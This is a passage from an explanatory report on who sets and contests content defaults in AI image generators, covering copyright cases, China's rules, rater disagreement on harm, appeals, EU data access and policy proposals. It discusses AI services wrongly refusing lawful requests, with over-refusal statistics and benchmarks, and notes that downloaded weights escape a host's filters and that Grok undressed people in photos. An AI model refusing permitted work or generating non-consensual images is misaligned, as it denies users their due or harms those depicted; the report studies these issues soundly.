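The case does not appear to have reached a judgment. It also had not visibly changed Midjourney's written rules by September 2026, when the company's community guidelines still did not mention copyrighted characters. Warner Bros. Discovery brought a similar suit in September 2025.

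Getty Images' case against Stability AI in London changed a default. Getty complained that certain prompts made Stable Diffusion reproduce its photographs. It dropped that claim during the trial in 2025, partly because Stability AI had blocked the prompts, although the block worked only on Stability AI's own service.

In November 2025 the High Court held in the same case that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy, because they do not store the pictures the model learned from. Getty obtained permission to appeal. A week after the London ruling, a Munich court found, by contrast, that song lyrics a language model had memorised were copies inside the model. If courts apply the Munich reasoning to image models, a rights holder could take legal action against a hub for distributing the weights. Under the London ruling, the rights holder would have to concentrate on what people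 and services generate.

### China's rules for public services

China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have been in force since August 2023. They make companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China responsible for the content it produces. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity, along with pornography, violence and other forbidden material. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. Providers whose services could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms.

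A 2024 technical standard set numerical thresholds for some of this. It required providers to maintain a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. It also required a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The 5 percent limit is unusual because it restricts overblocking, so a provider can't pass by refusing every question about Chinese history.

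China's generative AI rules do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company that only publishes weights abroad therefore has a different legal position from one that runs a Chinese app. The licence for the downloadable version of Alibaba's Qwen-Image, for example, contains no content rules.

But political limits can still end up in the weights. Under the 2024 standard, providers were to check each source of training data and reject any with more than 5 percent illegal or harmful content. A developer that plans to use one model for both its Chinese service and an open release has a reason to filter the data only once. A company can also put the political limits entirely in filters around its service, in which case people who download the model don't get those filters.

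Tests of Chinese language models suggest that both a separate filter and the model itself can restrict answers. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its app sometimes deleted an answer about a political subject while the user was reading it, which pointed to a separate filter. People who ran the downloaded weights avoided that filter, but the model still gave evasive answers to some of the same questions. An image model might behave differently, because it will draw something for any prompt unless someone trains it to decline.

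No published study appears to compare a Chinese image model's hosted service with its downloadable weights on the same political prompts. A researcher would need to run each prompt many times on both, in Chinese and English, using the same model version, and to test the weights with and without the developer's prompt rewriter. If the service refused "a man standing in front of a column of tanks" and the downloaded model drew it, the limit would be in the service.

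A bad picture from the downloaded model would be harder to interpret. The developer might have removed photographs of the event, or the training data might have contained very few. Researchers could compare the result with the model's pictures of equally obscure events that have no political significance. If it drew those well but failed on the forbidden ones, deliberate filtering would be the more likely explanation.

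## Who should decide, and how a default can be contested

The laws on image generators prohibit a few kinds of picture and leave most other defaults open. The EU's ban, for example, doesn't settle whether a company should let its model draw a charcoal nude of an imaginary adult, or how often the prompt "a doctor" should produce a woman. People who disagree about such defaults often disagree about who should set them.

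### Five answers

Midjourney decides its content defaults itself and tells users that its rules aren't up for a vote. The main advantage of developer control is that one known company can correct a mistake for everyone at once. X did so when it stopped Grok's account from undressing people in photographs, but only after a public scandal. A company can also loosen a rule just as quickly. A defender of developer control could reply that journalists and regulators at least knew which companies to press.

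Stability AI preferred to leave more of the decision to the community that builds on its models. In the 2023 *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Brooks argued on the company's behalf that AI should be more than "a handful of corporate labs building closed products". If many versions circulate, people who dislike one model's style or limits can choose another, and outsiders can examine each one. But nobody in the community has to repair a harmful version, and Kang and colleagues found that creators' groups mostly protected their own members. Brooks answered that existing law already governs what users do, so legislators should aim new rules at specific harms instead of the technology.

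At OpenAI, Joanne Jang argued that an AI company's staff should not decide what other people may create. Her argument is most persuasive for a lawful picture that depicts nobody real and that the user keeps private, because it's hard to name anyone it harms. The companies' contracts strengthen her case. In *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues read the terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. All six made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules, but gave them no information about the model's workings or control over them. Pandit and colleagues want stronger consumer protection, which is different from letting users set the rules, but their findings still support Jang's argument because it's hard to defend making users solely responsible for a system they can't control.

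A user's freedom can harm someone else, and the law doesn't always protect that person. In some countries, a man who generates nude images of a colleague and shows them to nobody may not be breaking any law. Supporters of user control would change the law for that case, because a filter broad enough to stop him might also refuse an art student.

Many users want looser limits. In *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025), which covers text apps as well as image generators, 55 percent of app reviews about content policies expressed dissatisfaction with them. About 23 percent complained about limits on mature or violent stories, and only 6 percent complained that filters let inappropriate content through. These figures mostly exclude the views of people who appear in other users' pictures, since they don't usually review the app.

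Wagner and Cetinic argue for clearer consent rules for the people these models depict. They point out that a model on a hub can be used to make unlimited pictures of a person, so removing one picture does little for that person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. Only 2,804 users had uploaded these models, and they made that choice for everyone depicted.

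A rule requiring consent for every likeness would let politicians veto cartoons of themselves. Civitai's ban on depicting real people removed even fan art of Indiana Jones. The EU's narrower rule avoids most of this problem by requiring consent only for realistic intimate or sexually explicit depictions of identifiable people, so a caricature of a minister remains legal.

The case for letting public authorities decide is that legislators have a democratic mandate, can consider people who aren't a company's customers, and can bind every company at once. In August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under its strictest rules for online services. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy at the Commission, said the service would be "held to a higher standard of scrutiny and accountability" because of its effect on citizens (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under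 strictest digital safety rules*).

Governments can also use content rules against their critics, as China's ban on politically forbidden content shows. Defenders of the European approach can reply that it lets companies challenge regulators' decisions in court. X is contesting a €120 million fine under the DSA, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the case on X's side.

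### What became of the case for openness

Brooks told the senators that outsiders can "look under the hood" of an open model to find risks and correct biases, but may have to trust a closed model's developer about its safety. Small firms can build on an open model without paying to train one, and run it without sending confidential data to another company.

Brooks also admitted that people could use such models to make unlawful deepfakes. No single measure would prevent this, so the statement proposed four layers of protection:

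- Developers filter the training data and tune the model.
- Companies that host the model filter prompts and pictures.
- The law punishes users who misuse it.
- Social networks and other services detect harmful results.

The claim about inspection has held up fairly well. Researchers have inspected open models to measure what data filtering and concept erasure achieve, which they could not have done with ChatGPT. But fewer developers now reveal what they trained on. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads of all kinds of models from Hugging Face, where several of them work. The share of downloads that were of models whose available training data was disclosed fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025.

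Filtering by hosts has been the least effective approach. Anyone hosting the open model could run it without a filter. Stability AI filtered its own hosted services, but Bouchaud and Semenzin found that few makers of Hugging Face Spaces did the same.

Stability AI has also moved away from relying on the law to restrain users, and its current terms forbid even some lawful pictures that people make at home. *Controversial Openness, an Exploration of Open Image Generation Assemblages* (Malevé, 2026) argues that Stability AI's kind of openness depends on ownership instead of replacing it. The company's experience supports this, since it gave away the weights but still had to deal with the owners of the training images. Malevé discusses Stable Horde, which distributes image generation across a network, as a more radical alternative that still doesn't break completely with Stability AI's approach.

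### Are open models more democratic?

Open models are more democratic in that almost anyone can take part. No company had to approve the hanbok model or the one for Afro hair. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI once accounted for 40 to 60 percent of Hugging Face downloads, and that developers outside the top 20 later increased their share from 20 percent to more than half. Much of this shift followed the release of Stable Diffusion, when hobbyists and online groups began publishing their own versions.

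Many people can publish a model, but downloads are concentrated in a few. In the same study, about 0.3 percent of models (2,875 of 851,000) received 49.6 percent of downloads. Automatic software inflates the counts for some old models, and the figures include language models, so they don't give the exact concentration among image generators. But image generation also relies heavily on a few base models. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most common base for LoRAs on Civitai. Brooks's statement calling for diversity cited an estimate that Stable Diffusion models produced up to 80 percent of all AI-generated images, which would mean many people were choosing among versions of one company's work.

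The hubs aren't run by vote either. When Hugging Face introduced a new content policy in August 2022, it left disputes over models and datasets to public discussion and published no principles for judging them. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how the company changed the policy in June 2023 and gave itself very broad discretion to remove content.

Making and sharing open models is therefore more like publishing than voting. Anyone can release a model, a few models get most of the users, and the people depicted have no say beforehand. An actress whose likeness is used can't outvote the 2,804 uploaders, and being free to upload her own model doesn't help her.

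### Are closed models more accountable?

Regulators can fine the owner of a closed model and customers can sue it, but holding the owner to account also requires knowing what it did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. IBM scored 95, and developers of open models as a group scored above average. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 points each. Neither company submitted a report, so the researchers prepared theirs, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Midjourney's V7 was the only dedicated image generator assessed, so the index is a better guide to these companies' habits than to image products in general.

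The contracts give users little help in contesting a default. Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six services clearly described its features in its terms, and all six could change the service without notice. A user who suddenly can't generate images for a lingerie catalogue may therefore have no written promise to cite.

The EU is trying to make one of these companies, OpenAI, more transparent. ChatGPT will have to undergo yearly risk assessments and independent audits, and OpenAI will have to share data with regulators and approved researchers. It has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, so OpenAI might argue that it doesn't cover image generation. Audits can also be shallow. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA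 Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) write that auditors of large platforms have mostly checked whether procedures exist, and that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report of the first round.

For now, closed developers are more accountable to authorities that can demand documents than to the people who use their products or appear in the pictures.

### One picture, many judgements of harm

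Whoever sets a permission default has to decide how harmful a picture must be before the system blocks it. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, tested whether people agree on this. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops image models. Their dataset is called DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation).

Rastogi and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs of prompts and pictures from a public collection of more than 6,000 that participants in a challenge had submitted as unsafe. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each pair, and the researchers gave priority to those that had split the raters most evenly. The main issue was bias in 450 pairs, sexual content in 300 and violence in 250.

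They then recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. One group was Black women aged 18 to 27, for example. Each person rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the pair and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. This produced about 32,000 responses, and people from 20 to 30 of the groups rated each pair.

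Overall agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The score is low partly because the researchers deliberately chose disputed pictures, and people would agree far more about uncontroversial ones.

Differences between broad groups were real but small. Women were more likely than men to give the higher score for harm to themselves, with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black raters compared with white raters, the probability was 0.57. For estimates of harm to others, these probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53.

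Some narrower groups had more distinctive views. Rastogi and colleagues measured this by dividing agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else:

GAI = IRR / XRR

- GAI is the group association index. Above 1, members agree with one another more than with outsiders.
- IRR is the agreement among the group's members.
- XRR is the agreement between members and outsiders.

The index was 1.04 for women as a whole but about 1.4 for the youngest Black raters and 1.3 for Black millennials.

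The researchers simulated small panels to see how this could affect a real safety test. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then counted the pairs that the group's panel would usually call unsafe but the other panel would usually call safe. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, there were 24 to 28 such pairs among the 450 about bias.

These results mean that what a single threshold blocks depends on who is on the panel as well as on the number chosen. In an invented example, one group rates a picture 3.8 for harm on average and another rates it 2.4, and the system blocks anything at 3 or above. A panel with 10 people from each group gives the picture an average of 3.1, so the system blocks it. A panel with 4 people from the first group and 16 from the second gives it 2.68, so the same picture passes under the same rule.

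Existing checks also disagree. The policy-trained raters called 24 percent of the pairs unsafe and two automatic classifiers 25 and 34 percent, but all three agreed that a pair was unsafe in only 9 percent of cases. Compared with the diverse raters, these checks most often missed bias. The study has no demographic information about the policy-trained raters, so it doesn't show whether training or background explains their judgements.

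DIVE doesn't provide a fairer threshold. Lowering the limit until no group objects would block many pictures that most people find harmless. A separate limit for each ethnicity would be crude, since a probability of 0.57 means people within each group disagree a lot. Letting users choose their own threshold makes more sense for pictures that only they will see, but it doesn't protect the people depicted in them. The raters also judged harm, not whether a company should refuse to generate the picture, and someone can find a picture offensive without wanting it blocked.

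### Ways to contest a default

People who object to a default have several ways to challenge it, though most of these are open only to some of them.

| Means | Who can use it | What it has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal of a refusal | Users, if the company offers one; sometimes only paying customers | Single decisions, with no known change to a general default |
| Flagging | Mostly people who can see the picture, model or tool | Single items; Hugging Face removed some of the deepfake models that journalists reported |
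| Opt-out from being depicted | People who know it exists and whom the model can draw from a name | Little that is visible for individuals; pressure from studios and agencies moved Sora towards opt-in |
| Adult settings | Adult users of services that have them | What Grok shows of imaginary adults |
| Outside audits | Researchers and journalists with time and skill | OpenAI added safeguards after Mindgard's tests; Hugging Face acknowledged a gap |
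| Legal access to platform data | Researchers who meet the EU's conditions | X's rules for researchers, but no image default so far |
| Switching models | Anyone who can find and run or pay for another | The user's own default and nobody else's |

The way to appeal a wrong refusal is often hard to find. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, found that the policies of 14 generative AI tools usually lacked specifics on how to appeal.

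One developer asked OpenAI's service for a fashion photograph of a woman wrapped in transparent plastic and got an error message saying the request was blocked as "sexual". The message included a request number and a link to the help site, but the developer reported finding no way to appeal there (*Moderation cannot be appealed, is this an OpenAI trick?*). The block is understandable, since the prompt said the plastic "reveals her form". OpenAI does accept appeals against account warnings, through a link in the warning email (*Why did I receive a warning about my account*). Users may therefore find it easier to contest an account warning than a single blocked image.

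Some companies make appeals a paid feature. The video company Synthesia accepts them only from customers on paid plans, according to its *Content Moderation Appeals*. D-ID, which also makes AI video, offers some customers a manual review and lets enterprise clients override its moderation in certain cases, according to its *Why was my image or text rejected by moderation*. But Magnific's *AI generation guidelines* let anyone contest a wrongly flagged image for free. Charging for reviews keeps their cost down, but it means a student faces a stricter default than a corporation with the same lawful picture.

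Flagging depends even more on the recipient's goodwill. The German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch flagged a post on X that advertised a way to see "your neighbor or a girl you know without clothes". X replied that the post didn't violate its policies, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*. In the EU, a user can take such a complaint to a regulator. X challenged how Ireland's media regulator handles these complaints and lost in the High Court, The Irish Times reported in *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026).

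### AlgorithmWatch's request to X

AlgorithmWatch wanted to automatically detect advertisements for nudification tools across large platforms, and needed the platforms' data to do so. Article 40(12) of the DSA requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights.

AlgorithmWatch applied to X in June 2025. X refused, saying the application "fails to demonstrate" a link to the risks named in the law. That is a strange reason to reject an application about non-consensual sexual images, and Marsh notes that X had sent the same text to many other applicants. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and later emailed staff directly, but got no answer. Apple and Google fairly readily gave it data from their app stores, and AlgorithmWatch's first tests suggested that the most obvious tools were hard to find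 there. Meta offered access under rules that Marsh found burdensome.

The European Commission found that X had accepted only 4.7 percent of researchers' requests for data, and €40 million of the fine it imposed on X in December 2025 was for failures on data access. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission also rejected the narrow reading of "systemic risk" that X had used to refuse AlgorithmWatch's request.

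Researchers have since gained a way to enforce access themselves. In February 2026, a Berlin appeal court ordered X to give data to Democracy Reporting International for a study of the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, who were on the winning side, explain in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (2026) that the court treated access as a right that researchers can claim where they are based. They would otherwise have had to sue in Ireland, where costs are high. Other German courts don't have to follow the ruling.

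X has promised faster decisions, free access and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) gives it six months from July 2026 to make these changes. The board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, and the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

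Even generous data access may leave out important material. Bekavac and Palmieri compared the posts users saw on Instagram during two elections with what Meta's research tool returned, and found that the tool's minimum follower counts alone excluded 49 percent of the posts. Small accounts that advertise nudification tools could be missing from a dataset for the same reason.

Public posts also can't show what an image generator refuses to make. Researchers would need a company's internal data to find that out. The DSA lets approved researchers request such data from the largest services, under rules that the European Commission published in *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). Researchers in Britain are in a worse position. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how X and Meta have closed tools that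 academics used to rely on.

### Proposals and their costs

Companies could publish both how often their systems refuse harmless requests and how often they produce forbidden images, since either rate is easy to improve by making the other worse. *OVERT* (2025) provides a test with 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones. A system that refused 460 of the harmless prompts would have a 10 percent refusal rate on them, though its rate on harmless requests in ordinary traffic would be lower.

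This would cost lawful users almost nothing. At an assumed four cents a picture, running every prompt once would cost a small developer about $255, not counting the work of grading the results. Developers can easily train a model to pass a fixed public test, so someone independent would need to add new prompts regularly.

Users could also get a specific reason for a refusal and a human review. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) recommends formal appeals in which users can supply context. The DSA offers a model for the explanation. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a hosting service that restricts a user's content must state the facts and the rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to seek redress. That duty probably doesn't cover a refusal to generate an image, so legislators would have to extend it. They would also have to require more detail, because *Towards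 More Granular Reasoning* (2026) reports that over 99.8 percent of these statements cite the company's own terms, usually with little other detail.

Human review is affordable for a large company but difficult for a small one. Suppose a service wrongly blocks 4 million requests a week, one in a hundred of those users appeals, and each review takes two minutes. The reviews would take about 1,330 hours, a week's work for 33 people. A hobbyist who runs a free Space has no staff, so a duty to provide human review should apply only above a certain size. Users who appeal would also give up some privacy, since a reviewer has to see the request.

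For hosted tools, Hugging Face could supply a filter that is on by default and that a Space's maker can switch off. Applied to every image tool, it would block some life drawings and medical illustrations, and the extra computing could burden people who run free tools. Limiting it to tools that edit uploaded photographs of people would spare the art student, who starts from a text prompt, while covering the undressing requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded. Makers who switched the filter off could not claim to have overlooked the issue. Of the proposals, this one seems to achieve the most for the effort, because it puts the work on one company instead of thousands of hobbyists.

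Hubs could also share a list of the SHA256 hashes of models they have banned. Such a list could have caught many of the celebrity models that users moved from Civitai to Hugging Face, and checking uploads against it would take few resources even for a small hub. But changing a single byte of a model file, or merging the model with another, produces a new hash. *What Lurks Within?* therefore tests which subjects a model can draw, although strange trigger words make it hard to know which prompts to test.

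With a shared ban list, one hub's mistake or one payment firm's dislike of hypnosis could remove a lawful creator's model everywhere. The list should give the reason for each ban, cover only sexual images of children and non-consensual models of real people, and let creators challenge an entry. Handling those challenges would require funding.

Hubs could go further and require proof of consent before anyone publishes a model of a real person, which would address Wagner and Cetinic's complaint most directly. This rule would also stop a satirist from publishing a model of a prime minister, and force small hubs to store identity documents that they may not be able to keep safe. An exception for political satire would help the satirist, but the hub would have to judge what counts as satire, and people could still use the published model to make sexual pictures.
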